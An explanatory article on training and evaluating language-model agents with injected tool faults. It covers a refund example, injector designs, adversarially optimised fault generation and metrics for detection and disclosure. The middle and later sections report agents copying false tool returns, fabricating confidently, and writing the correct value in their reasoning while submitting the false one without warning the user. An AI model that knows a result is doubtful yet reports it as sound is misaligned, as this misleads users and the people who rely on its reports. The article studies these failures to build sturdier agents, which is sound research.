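# Training language-model agents on tool trajectories with injected faults

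## What is an injected tool fault, and why train on one?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web search, a database or a program that issues refunds. At each step the model writes a call, software runs it, and the result, known as the tool return, comes back as text for the model to read. A tool fault is a return that is wrong or missing. An injected fault is one that researchers cause on purpose, by replacing or altering the return before the agent reads it. Researchers inject faults to test agents and also to train them, hoping that the agents will learn to notice faults, work around them and tell the user.

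A customer writes to a shop to return a pair of headphones and mentions that they cost a little under $90. The agent's call to the order-lookup tool succeeds and returns a complete record with the right item, date and delivery status, but it lists the price as $189 instead of the $89 the shop charged. The agent calls the refund tool for $189, the payment goes through, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The full record of this attempt, including the messages, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their returns, is a trajectory.

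Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark for e-commerce agents, write the loop behind such a trajectory in three steps:

a_t = A(q, h_t, T)

o_t = E(a_t)

h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

The agent A picks an action a_t based on the user's request q, the history so far h_t and the available tools T. The environment E returns an observation o_t, and then the action and observation join the history. This last step doesn't check whether o_t is true, so the $189 enters the history just as $89 would have, and every later action depends on it.

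The lookup could also have failed with a timeout or an HTTP error code, which would be an announced error because the failure carries its own signal. The $189 is a silent fault, a well-formed return whose content is wrong, stale or incomplete. In the typical case described by *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), the tool returns well-formed data with status code 200 (the web's code for success), but the number is wrong. Silent faults also occur without anyone injecting them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, traces some to limits in the data behind a tool and others to features that a service's website offers but its programming interface lacks. An agent can then mistake a partial result for all the evidence.

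A silent fault returns a wrong but usable value, so the agent doesn't see that anything is missing, as it would after an open failure. In RITE, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by stopping recorded workflows at 167 points, giving ten models three versions of each, and letting them continue freely. The versions contained the correct value, a plausible wrong one, or an open failure. Silent faults cut task success to roughly half its level with correct values, and were consistently harder to handle than open failures at the same point.

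### Three ways to train an agent

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example trajectories. Training adjusts the model to lower the sum of −log P(t_k | i, t_<k), where P is the probability the model assigns to token t_k (a word or piece of a word) given the input i and the tokens before it. For agents, that sum normally covers only the text the agent should write, and the tool returns serve as context. An SFT example for the refund case might show an agent that notices the conflict between $189 and the customer's message, looks up the invoice and refunds $89. The model learns to reproduce everything the agent wrote, and SFT does not mark the invoice check as the step that mattered.

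Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same history. Given the order record with $189 in it, the preferred response checks the invoice and the rejected one pays out. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by minimising −log S(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)). Here S is the logistic function, and Δ is the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and that of a frozen copy of the starting model. The subscripts w and l denote the preferred and rejected responses, and the constant β controls how close the new model stays to the frozen copy. Because both responses follow the same history, including the false return, training compares only what the agent does next.

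Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning and needs no example responses. The model generates several trajectories from one prompt, known as rollouts, and a scoring rule gives each a reward, say 1 for the right refund and 0 otherwise. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, state the central quantity, the advantage of rollout i:

Â_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

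Here r_i is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go. Suppose one rollout in a group of four refunds the correct amount, $89. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four refund $189, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO can therefore strengthen only what the model already does some of the time.

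### How often agents accept false returns

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems together with a calculator's output. In one condition, they corrupted that output by changing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign. GPT-3.5 scored 85.3% at its best without a tool, 98.7% with the working calculator and 22.7% with the broken one. GPT-4 fell less, from 89.7% without a tool to 76.0% with the broken one. The models tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to reason step by step, adding a one-line warning that the tool could err raised its score from 46% to 81%.

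Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output. Models could often reject a wrong value on problems where they had copied it when asked for the answer. Once warned, the smaller models became more likely to reject correct values too. These tests were single prompts with the output pasted in, so the models never chose to call a tool.

The same pattern appears when agents run their own searches. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent loop and prompt fixed and varied only what the search tool returned. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on F1 (word overlap with the right answer, out of 100) with faithful results, 22.3 with no evidence, and 4.7 with paragraphs from the wrong pages. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions.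 Misleading results can therefore be worse than none, at least while they continue. When only an early result was false and later searches could return good evidence, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1.

Scores like these measure how much performance drops, but not whether the agent repeated the false value or lost track of the task. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tracked the false value across 14 models and three tools. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and rewrote real search results to support a believable wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarises a document on request, and they falsified one main claim in its summary. The third was a code executor for arithmetic. They scaled the number it printed up or down by a factor of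 at most two and flipped the sign in half of the problems.

They report two measures. The adoption rate is the share of cases exposed to the false value in which the agent's final answer uses it. The override rate is the same share among items that the model answers correctly without the tool, which here means in at least two of three tries. The means over the 14 models were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
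|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adoption can be reasonable, because an agent often searches when the model lacks the answer and so has no grounds to doubt a believable result. The override rate is harder to excuse. A model whose knowledge stops at some date has reason to prefer a fresh source for facts that change, but the pooled override rate in search was almost as high on facts that never change (53.9%) as on facts that change fast (56.1%). All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

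That defence is even weaker for arithmetic. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems unaided, yet it gave the executor's false number on 60.2% of those it could solve. Adoption was much lower when the number looked more obviously wrong, with a pooled rate of 56.3% when the researchers kept the sign and 14.7% when they flipped it. Resistance to one tool's false outputs is also a poor guide to resistance to another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false executor outputs but 67.7% of the false search results.

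Stronger models did better on search, but their adoption rates were still high. On a subset of 90 questions, Yang and colleagues found adoption rates of 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. The sample is too small to rank the four models reliably (the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 41.1% to 62.7%).

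Agents rarely disclosed the faults, meaning they rarely told the user that a return looked wrong or conflicted with other evidence. Across search and code execution, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false value carried a warning, and the figure drops to 1.5% without one model that warned unusually often. Errors also compound. In tasks that combined a retrieved fact with a calculation, six models averaged over 98% when the returns were correct and between 19.8% and 26.2% when both tools returned false values. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of its faulted runs ended in a confident fabrication, and that these began when the agent accepted bad data the first time it saw it, before any retry.

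### Why fault-free training may reward copying

One explanation is how developers train agents. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically build and post-train agents with reliable tools, then deploy them with unreliable ones. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap, as does *Learning to Act under Noise*, which shares some of its authors. All three papers argue for noisier environments, and none surveys how commercial models are trained.

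If the description is right, a model gains no advantage in training from checking tool returns when every return is correct. Under SFT, the value in each example answer matches the value in the return, so a model that copies fits those answers as well as one that checks first. Under GRPO, a rollout that copies the return correctly earns the full reward. A rollout that checks first can at best equal that, and it earns less whenever the check leads it to reject a correct value or run out of steps.

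A small calculation shows what false returns change. Let f be the share of returns that are false, d the chance that a check catches and repairs a false one, e the chance that a check rejects a correct one and so spoils the answer, and c the cost of the extra steps. With a right answer worth 1, checking every return changes the expected reward by

f·d − (1 − f)·e − c

At f = 0, checking cannot produce a net gain. With the invented values d = 0.6, e = 0.1 and c = 0.02, checking gains 0.23 per task if half the returns are false, but loses 0.11 if one in a hundred is false. Injecting faults can therefore make checking useful during training, but the same habit can reduce accuracy at the much lower fault rate an agent may meet in use.

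The argument that fault-free training teaches models to copy is less certain than it sounds. The closest supporting evidence involves text passages rather than tools. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a relevant passage placed before each answer, and the models came to rely more on the passage and less on what they already knew. On NQ Conflict, which tests whether models use the context they receive, Llama 2 scored 75.1%, compared with 54.1% under standard tuning. This was the intended result, since the passages were good. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports a cruder form of copying, in which a model quickly learned during fine-tuning to repeat whatever name appeared in the prompt's premise. It never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant, although the training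 set contained just as many of those. Adding cases where copying fails may therefore not be enough to stop it.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites contrary evidence from Goyal and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on answers a model already knows makes it rely more on its memory and less on the context. Correct returns could therefore teach a model to rely on either the returns or its memory, depending on whether it needed the returns. In the one direct test on tool use, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on successful trajectories with only correct returns, and adoption of false search results changed by −1.2, +12.1 and −6.1 points. That test used 194 trajectories and models whose developers had already finished training them, so it provides little evidence about how the habit of adopting false results first arose. The copying argument is at most a plausible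 explanation of why agents have had little reason to check what tools return.

An agent may learn to check tool returns regardless of what first taught it to copy them, so the case for training on injected faults does not depend on that history. Training the refund agent on thousands of trajectories with wrong prices might improve detection, so that the agent stops paying out $189 because it notices the clash with the customer's message. The skill might also carry over to a held-out fault type, one that training left out, such as a stale delivery address. But training might also reduce the agent's trust in correct tools. An agent that learned to reject every price would have an adoption rate of zero, but it would also have lower clean accuracy, which is task accuracy when every tool return is correct, and a higher false distrust rate, the share of correct returns that it flags or rejects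 as wrong.

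## How are faulty tool returns made and placed in training data?

Researchers expose an agent to faulty tool returns, such as wrong prices, with an injector. This software sits between the agent and its tools, intercepts each call and controls what comes back. It also records which returns it altered. That record can supply the training label, for instance that a returned price of $189 was false and the refund based on it was a mistake.

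### Inside one injector

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues set out an injector as an explicit algorithm. It runs on top of existing test environments, such as a simulated shop with customers, orders and refund tools, and handles each call as follows:

1. The agent calls a tool, and the injector intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. If the injector has blocked that tool for the whole episode (one attempt at a task), it returns a failure message and the tool never runs.
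3. Otherwise the injector checks two counters. If the episode has used up its allowance of random faults, or this tool has just had two faults in a row, the call runs normally.
4. If both counters permit a fault, the injector draws an outcome at random from the probabilities below.
5. For an announced error, it returns the error message without running the tool.
6. For a silent fault, it runs the tool, takes the true return o* and hands the agent an altered version, C(o*).
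7. For a clean outcome, it runs the tool and passes on o* unchanged.

| Outcome | Probability | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | The true return |
| Timeout (announced) | 0.06 | A message that the request timed out after 30 seconds |
| Rate limit (announced) | 0.05 | HTTP 429, too many requests |
| Server error (announced) | 0.05 | HTTP 500, 502 or 503 |
| Malformed response (announced) | 0.04 | Garbled output or a parsing failure |
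| Authorisation error (announced) | 0.03 | HTTP 401 or 403 |
| Schema drift (announced) | 0.03 | A complaint about an unknown or missing field |
| Partial data (silent) | 0.05 | A valid record with important fields emptied |
| Stale value (silent) | 0.04 | An earlier state, such as "pending" for a delivered order |
| Factual error (silent) | 0.05 | A value moved by 10% to 25% |

Announced errors total 26% of calls, and silent faults total 14%. A factual error would change the price of the $89 headphones to roughly $67 to $80 or $98 to $111, which is much harder to spot than $189.

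Whether the tool runs matters most for tools that change something. If the refund tool returns an injected timeout, no money has moved and the agent can safely try again. If it returns a silent fault, the refund has gone through and only the confirmation is wrong, so a second call could pay the customer twice. Real services can also fail after carrying out part of a request, a case that Chen and colleagues leave out. An agent trained in this environment could therefore learn that retrying after a timeout is always safe, which may not be true of a real payment service.

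The allowance is five random faults per episode, with at most two in a row on the same tool. Suppose an agent makes ten calls and none of its tools is blocked. Each call escapes a silent fault with probability 0.86, so without any cap the share of episodes containing at least one would be

1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. The allowance of five hardly changes this, since it prevents a first silent fault only when five announced errors have already occurred, and the share falls to about 77%. In the first two phases of training, though, the allowance is two faults, which brings the share down to about 56%. (Both capped figures ignore the limit on consecutive faults, which depends on how the agent spreads its calls over tools.) That limit has a side effect of its own. After two faults in a row, the next call to the same unblocked tool is always clean, so blind repetition works better here than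 it would against a service that stays broken.

Chen and colleagues describe these rates as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail. The mix of faults may be unrealistic too. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* confirmed 91 silent failures by hand in 15 scientific tools. Missing data or fields came up 38 times, problems with searching, filtering or ranking 20 times, and mismatched, incorrect or ambiguous data only 6 times. In one case, a database's programming interface returned nothing for the organism field of a metabolic model, although other pages on the database's website showed the organism. The auditors looked for failures where the tools' documentation hinted at them, so the counts don't measure how often each kind of failure occurs. But they suggest that omissions deserve more weight than altered numbers, whereas Bench2Robust gives partial data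 and factual errors 5% each. Many of these defects are built into the interface, so repeating the call produces the same gap.

### Retry, switch or stop

Random faults alone make it hard to tell good recovery from luck. If a timeout happens to clear on the next call, an agent that repeats everything looks skilled, and if it happens to persist, an agent that made a sensible choice looks poor. Chen and colleagues therefore fix at the start of each episode what recovery will require, using three scenarios:

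- **Retry works.** The injector blocks no tool that the task needs. Random faults still occur, but the original route remains open.
- **A switch is needed.** The task has at least two equivalent routes, and the injector picks one at random and blocks it throughout. If the tool that looks up a single order is blocked, for example, the agent can use one that lists all of the customer's orders.
- **No path remains.** The injector blocks every route that could complete the task, so the right response is to stop and hand the case to a person.

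The researchers added five alternative tools to the simulated shop's original 16 to make switching possible. One finds a product by name instead of by its identifier, and another checks whether an item is available for exchange. Training starts with episodes where retrying works and ends with a mix in which retrying works in 30% of episodes, switching tools works in 45%, and no path works in 25%.

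Blocked calls are announced failures, and they do not count towards the allowance of five. The scenarios therefore control whether an agent can get past an announced failure, but they do little to control whether it can discover a silent one, and may make discovery harder. When two tools can supply the same price, the agent can compare their results. If the injector blocks one tool to force a switch, the other can still return a false price, and the agent can no longer check it against the first.

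### Other ways of making a false return

Changing a value by a random percentage works for prices but not for text, so for their search test Yang and colleagues use one fixed false answer per question and have a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrite the results. If no result addresses the question, the model adds the false answer to the most relevant result. The procedure also removes the correct answer from web addresses and discards any result that still contains it. Further searches on the same question return the same false answer.

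The choice of false answer matters as much as the rewriting. In search, the mean adoption rate was 68.0% for plausible false answers, which were once true or are easy to confuse with the truth. It was 36.9% for invented names and absurd numbers, such as the year 54543, and 12.6% for answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" as the German chancellor. A training set made mostly of these mismatched answers would give an agent little practice with the faults it is most likely to accept.

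For the code executor, Yang and colleagues use a formula. Let o be a number that the program prints and o′ the number that the agent sees:

o′ = s × o × r, if d = +1

o′ = s × o ÷ r, if d = −1

r = 1 + p/100

Here d sets whether the number grows or shrinks, s is +1 to keep the sign or −1 to flip it, and p sets the size of the error. If the program prints 240 and p is 25, then r is 1.25. The agent sees 300 when d and s are both +1, and 192 when d is −1 and s is +1. With s at −1, the results are −300 and −192. For plausible errors, p is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, so half of the draws fall below 10 and give a factor of less than 1.1. In a second condition, p is drawn from 101 to 10,000.

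*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tests six models on tasks with several user turns and injects only one fault per trial. Its silent fault changes a number by 20% to 60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field. The return keeps its type and shape, the environment stays as a successful call would have left it, and later calls work normally. Using a single fault at a known point makes it easier to attribute what the agent does next to that fault than in an episode with several.

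Other injectors give a language model more freedom. *Learning to Act under Noise* (by a different team, also Chen and colleagues) uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to alter a random subset of tool returns in some rollouts while the agent works. The model can replace a return with an error, cut it short, add incorrect or inconsistent information, or pad it with needless detail. This produces a wider range of text than a formula can, but free rewrites are harder to score because a program cannot simply look for one false value chosen in advance.

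For their benchmark AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues also search for the most damaging instructions to give such a model:

θ* = arg max over θ of L(A, G(x; θ)), provided that G(x; θ) remains solvable

G is the model that makes the faults, θ its instructions, x the original task, and L the loss in performance of a fixed reference agent A. The researchers then freeze the best instructions and use them against every agent they test. The requirement that the task stay solvable prevents G from making it impossible. For silent faults, this helps only if "solvable" means that the agent can find the information it needs as well as take the right actions. An agent may still be able to refund $89, for example, when it has no way to find out that $89 is the right amount.

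### Writing faults into stored data

All of these injectors act while the agent is running. Editing a training set once and storing it would take less work, and *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 16 types of edit. Four introduce typing errors or paraphrases into user requests and tool descriptions. Six add a distracting tool, such as one with the same name as the correct tool but the wrong parameters. The other six make the names or descriptions of competing tools misleading, for instance through claims about cost or response time. Fixed rules produce most of the edits and language models write the rest. *AgentRobustBench* uses an older model, GPT-4o-mini, for the typing errors because stronger models tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to make them.

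These edits change what the agent reads before its first call, so none of them is a false tool return, and they can be stored in a file before training begins. Zhou and colleagues argue that run-time errors cannot be prepared in advance, because an error has to follow a call that the model itself makes. They therefore use timeouts and five other announced errors only for testing.

That limit does not apply if the call is stored as well. In their reinforcement learning on search, Yang and colleagues save the start of a trajectory, up to and including the search results, and let the model continue from there. Each of 452 questions appears once with correct results and once with corrupted ones. Saving the start guarantees that the model encounters the fault, which a live injector cannot do if the model never makes the relevant call. But the model gets no practice in choosing the search that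 produced the false result.

### When can an agent learn to spot a silent fault?

However a false return is made, its label depends on information the agent may not have. For example, an injector that runs a tool and then alters the price it returns has the true price, but the agent may not. The agent can learn to detect the fault only if it has, or can get, evidence that the price is wrong. That evidence can come from the model's existing knowledge, a constraint that the return violates, or a second source.

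An agent can detect that the $189 price for the headphones is wrong because it conflicts with the customer's message and an invoice lookup can show the correct price. A training example that includes this check teaches steps that would also work on other orders.

In an undetectable version, the customer gives no price and no other tool has one. The order record lists $98, a believable price for headphones, and a second query returns the same number. The agent can't distinguish this record from a correct one for a $98 pair. A training example in which the agent calls the price suspicious teaches the model to question ordinary prices. If the agent then refunds $89, the example also teaches the model to produce a number it had no means of finding.

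Bayes' rule makes the difference precise:

odds that the return is false, given the evidence = prior odds × P(evidence | false) / P(evidence | correct)

At Bench2Robust's rates, 14 of every 74 returns without an error message, or 19%, are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that the customer's message clashes with 90% of false records and, because customers sometimes misremember, with 5% of correct ones. A clash is then 18 times as likely when the record is false, so seeing one raises the probability that the return is false from 19% to 81%. In the undetectable version, a clash is equally likely whether the record is false or correct, so the probability stays at 19% however long the agent reasons.

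What a model learns from undetectable faults depends on the training method. Under SFT, a model fits the labels best by matching their frequency. If the examples rejected every false return and accepted every correct one, the model would learn to reject about 19% of returns that look alike, whether true or false. Under GRPO with a reward for the right refund, accepting the price succeeds 81% of the time, so the model would learn to accept it. If the reward also gave credit for flagging false prices, and more than half of such returns were false, the model could learn to flag them all. In each case, the model would learn how often the injector inserts faults, but not how to tell which returns are false.

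Results from untrained models fit the idea that models are less likely to adopt a false tool return when they have evidence against it. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted a false claim about a paper in 24.0% of cases when the paper predated their knowledge cutoffs, and in 55.4% when it appeared afterwards. In search, adoption was 59.7% for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change fast. When a false number from the code executor had the correct sign, models adopted it in 20.5% of addition problems and 64.4% of multiplication problems, which are harder to check without a tool. The papers, questions and problems differ in other ways too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of evidence. Models also adopted some false claims about familiar material, so they don't always use the evidence they have.

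An agent needs less knowledge of the particular fact to detect a violated constraint. Kraishan gives as examples a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity, a stock symbol that doesn't match the company in the request, and a list that has lost an item since the agent last saw it. If the first call had also omitted that item, the list would have looked complete. Similarly, a stale "pending" status is suspicious when the customer wants to return headphones that have already arrived, but not when the customer is asking where they are.

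Whether a second source exists depends on a detail of the injector that is easy to overlook, namely what happens when the agent asks again:

| Injector | What a repeated request returns | Does repeating it provide evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Bench2Robust | A new random draw, usually clean | Yes, if the two returns differ |
| Kraishan | The true value, since the fault fires only once | Yes |
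| Yang and colleagues, search | Results supporting the same false answer | No |
| Yang and colleagues, code executor | The number with the same scaling factor | No |

An agent trained with either of the first two injectors could learn to expose false returns by asking twice, but that habit would fail against a database that is wrong every time. Testing a tool on a question with a known answer can expose a fault that repetition misses. For example, the code executor scales every number that a program prints, so an agent that asked it to print 1 would see the scaling factor.

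A single return can also contain evidence that it is faulty. In a quarter of the corrupted openings that Yang and colleagues use for reinforcement learning, one search result gives a plausible false answer and the other four give the correct one. A model that knows nothing about the subject can still notice the disagreement. Another quarter contain a plausible false answer but no correct results, so the model depends mainly on its own knowledge.

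Whether a fault can be detected therefore depends on both the fault and the model. Yang and colleagues collected their SFT examples of resistance from Qwen3-30B, keeping trajectories in which it received a false result and still answered correctly. They used the same examples to train GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. In examples where Qwen3-30B resisted because it had already learned the fact, a model that hasn't learned it is trained on an agent rejecting a believable result for no visible reason. One safeguard would be to ask each model the question without tools before training, and to keep the example only if the model answers correctly or the trajectory contains other evidence for the answer.

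## How can one tell whether an agent detected a fault?

Papers that train agents on injected faults mostly report the task pass rate, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly. *Bench2Robust* reports this rate with and without faults. *Learning to Act under Noise* reports average success over four attempts and the share of tasks solved in at least one of the four. These metrics show whether an agent completed the task, but not whether it detected a fault.

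An agent can pass a task without noticing the injected fault. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, asked agents 118 questions about small data tables and falsified one tool return per task, leaving the tables intact. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% correctly. When they made it start over and kept the second answer, it scored 100%. The agent was not told to check anything on the second attempt and could not see its first answer. It could succeed just because the injector had already inserted the task's one fault during the first attempt.

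An agent can also notice a fault and still fail. The refund agent might see that $189 clashes with the customer's message, then run out of steps while looking for the invoice. The pass rate on faulted tasks combines both cases:

pass rate = n·p₁ + (1 − n)·p₀

Here n is the share of episodes in which the agent notices the fault, p₁ is its pass rate when it notices, and p₀ is its pass rate when it doesn't. If p₁ and p₀ are equal, training could raise n from 0 to 1 without changing the overall pass rate. They were almost equal in Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where agents recovered 55.6% of the time after noticing and 55.7% of the time otherwise. This is partly because those figures combine different fault types, and the fault that agents noticed least was also one of the easiest to recover from. Within a fault type, noticing was associated with better odds of recovery (an odds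 ratio of 1.51), but the odds ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan also held the model fixed.

An agent can also pass a task without following procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports such breaches in 27% to 78% of the successes it examined.

### Noticing, rejecting, recovering and disclosing

Four events need separate measures:

| Event | In the refund example | Measure on faulted episodes |
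|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent writes that $189 conflicts with the customer's message | Share in which it questions the return, set against the same share for correct returns |
| Rejecting | It does not refund $189 | One minus the adoption rate |
| Recovering | It refunds $89 | Share that end in the right answer or state, set against fault-free runs |
| Disclosing | It reports that the order record shows the wrong price | Share in which the final message warns the user |

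An agent can reject a false value without recovering the right one. In one code-executor test by Yang and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B gave the false number on 28 of 100 problems, the right number on 17 and a third number on the other 55. A third number doesn't always mean the agent rejected the false value, because it could have removed a suspicious minus sign and reported the rest. One minus the adoption rate is therefore an upper limit on the rejection rate.

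Extra tool calls can suggest that an agent noticed a fault, but it may call again for other reasons, and a check may not help. Tao and Yin count a call as a check only if it is new, comes after the false return, and produces evidence relevant to the task. In 1,572 runs where the injector could also corrupt later returns, they found 101 in which the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned corrupted data. The agents in those 78 runs may have done all they could, but the rate at which agents adopt false answers would not show this on its own.

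### Faulted runs against fault-free runs

Kraishan measured fault detection and recovery separately on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as file systems and travel booking. The six models were one reasoning and one ordinary model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model attempted every task twice under five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a silently corrupted value. An extra set of runs with a changed prompt brought the total to 1,920 trials.

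Kraishan measured noticing with a judge model, which read one tool call, its return and what the agent wrote next, and labelled whether the agent had treated the return as a problem. The judge was not told whether there was a fault. Its labels matched a person's on 85.9% of 92 trials. Kraishan had first tried to separate agents that acknowledged an anomaly from agents that noticed one and explained it away, but the judge's labels and the person's differed too often for that distinction to be usable.

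For recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the environment with the state that the same model reached on a fault-free run of the same task. Only a match on every field counted. Because agents vary from run to run, Kraishan also compared the two fault-free runs with each other, and these matched in just 63.3% of cases. That figure, not 100%, is the standard for the faulted runs:

| Condition | Agent treated the return as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
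|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | about 0 |
| Timeout (announced) | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool (announced) | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter (announced) | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Corrupted value (silent) | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

When a second fault-free run is included for comparison, the estimated effect of a timeout is under four points, which is within ordinary variation. Without that run, a timeout would seem to make 40% of tasks fail. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

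The noticing rates need a baseline as well, because agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Suppose they would have raised the same false alarms in the faulted trials, independently of the fault. The share of silent faults that they noticed for a real reason would then be

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

or 44%, compared with 88% for announced errors. A training study that reports only a higher noticing rate could be reporting more false alarms.

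Silent corruption barely changed the final state of the environment, although agents missed it in 41% of trials. The final state reflects what an agent did, but not what it told the user. For example, it would show a false refund but not a false delivery date in a message. Measuring recovery by the final state therefore works only if someone also grades the agent's messages to the user.

Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. This could explain some of the gap in noticing.

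### Agents that notice and still adopt

Yang and colleagues examined runs in which the agent had adopted a false value and checked whether it had expressed any doubt. Only 4.2% of the answers warned the user, and two thirds of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B's search answers. That model warned the user in about half of the search answers in which it adopted a false value, so a warning doesn't show that the agent rejected the value.

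The reasoning behind these answers was often less trusting. A judge model read the reasoning attached to each final answer, but not the answer itself. It looked for an explicit statement that a return was wrong, suspicious or in conflict with something else, and separately for any mention of the correct value. Two Qwen models expose their full reasoning:

| Model and tool | Adopting runs | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the correct value | Warns the user |
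|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code executor | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code executor | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |

In most of the code-executor runs, the model wrote down the right number but submitted the wrong one. The conflict figures are probably somewhat high, because the label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting, and because in a check on search traces, human annotators rejected by majority vote about 16% of the conflicts the judge reported. The GPT models mentioned conflicts far less often, in 4.1% and 13.8% of adopting code-executor runs, but their developer releases only summaries of the reasoning, so the figures may be low because the summaries omit some mentions.

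Agents may submit a number they doubt because the prompt told them to use the executor to solve the problem. Across six models, adoption of false numbers fell from 40.2% to 1.8% when the same kind of number came in the user's message instead of from the executor. The two set-ups also differ in that only the one with the executor gives the agent a tool. Still, the models could evidently do better on these problems than they did with the executor. Training that only produces more doubt in the reasoning might not change their answers.

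On other tasks, agents show little doubt. For *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. They graded expressed awareness separately from behaviour at the first visible error. In 27 runs the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 it carried a corrupted value forward. The one agent that clearly stated a problem gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The alterations were to instructions, background documents and tool descriptions as well as to data. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often doubt leads to recovery. The contrast with arithmetic is still plausible, because a model can redo a sum without a tool but can't reconstruct a company's policy document.

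Disclosure also depends on whether the agent has a chance to write a message. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied conflicts between an agent's memory and its written procedures. In 876 of the 887 runs where the agent settled the conflict by calling a tool, it produced no text. If the refund agent's episodes end with the payment call, its disclosure rate will be zero even if it noticed the fault. A fair test asks the agent for a closing message and reports how many episodes lack one.

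### What a probe can and cannot show

A model might also register a fault without writing anything about it. To look for this, Yang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). A probe of this kind computes

ŷ = S(w·h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w and b are fitted to labelled examples, and S is the logistic function. The researchers took h just after the first return from the code executor, before the model wrote anything more. They used only episodes in which the agent went on to accept the number, and trained the probe to separate correct numbers from false ones. Each problem's episodes stayed together, so the probe never faced a problem on which it had trained.

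AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random false case above a random correct one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The probes' AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

So the activations differ consistently between false returns that the agent accepts and correct ones. This does not show that the model uses the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a representation can hold information that the rest of the computation never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this in other tasks by removing features from a model's activations. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the output much more than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

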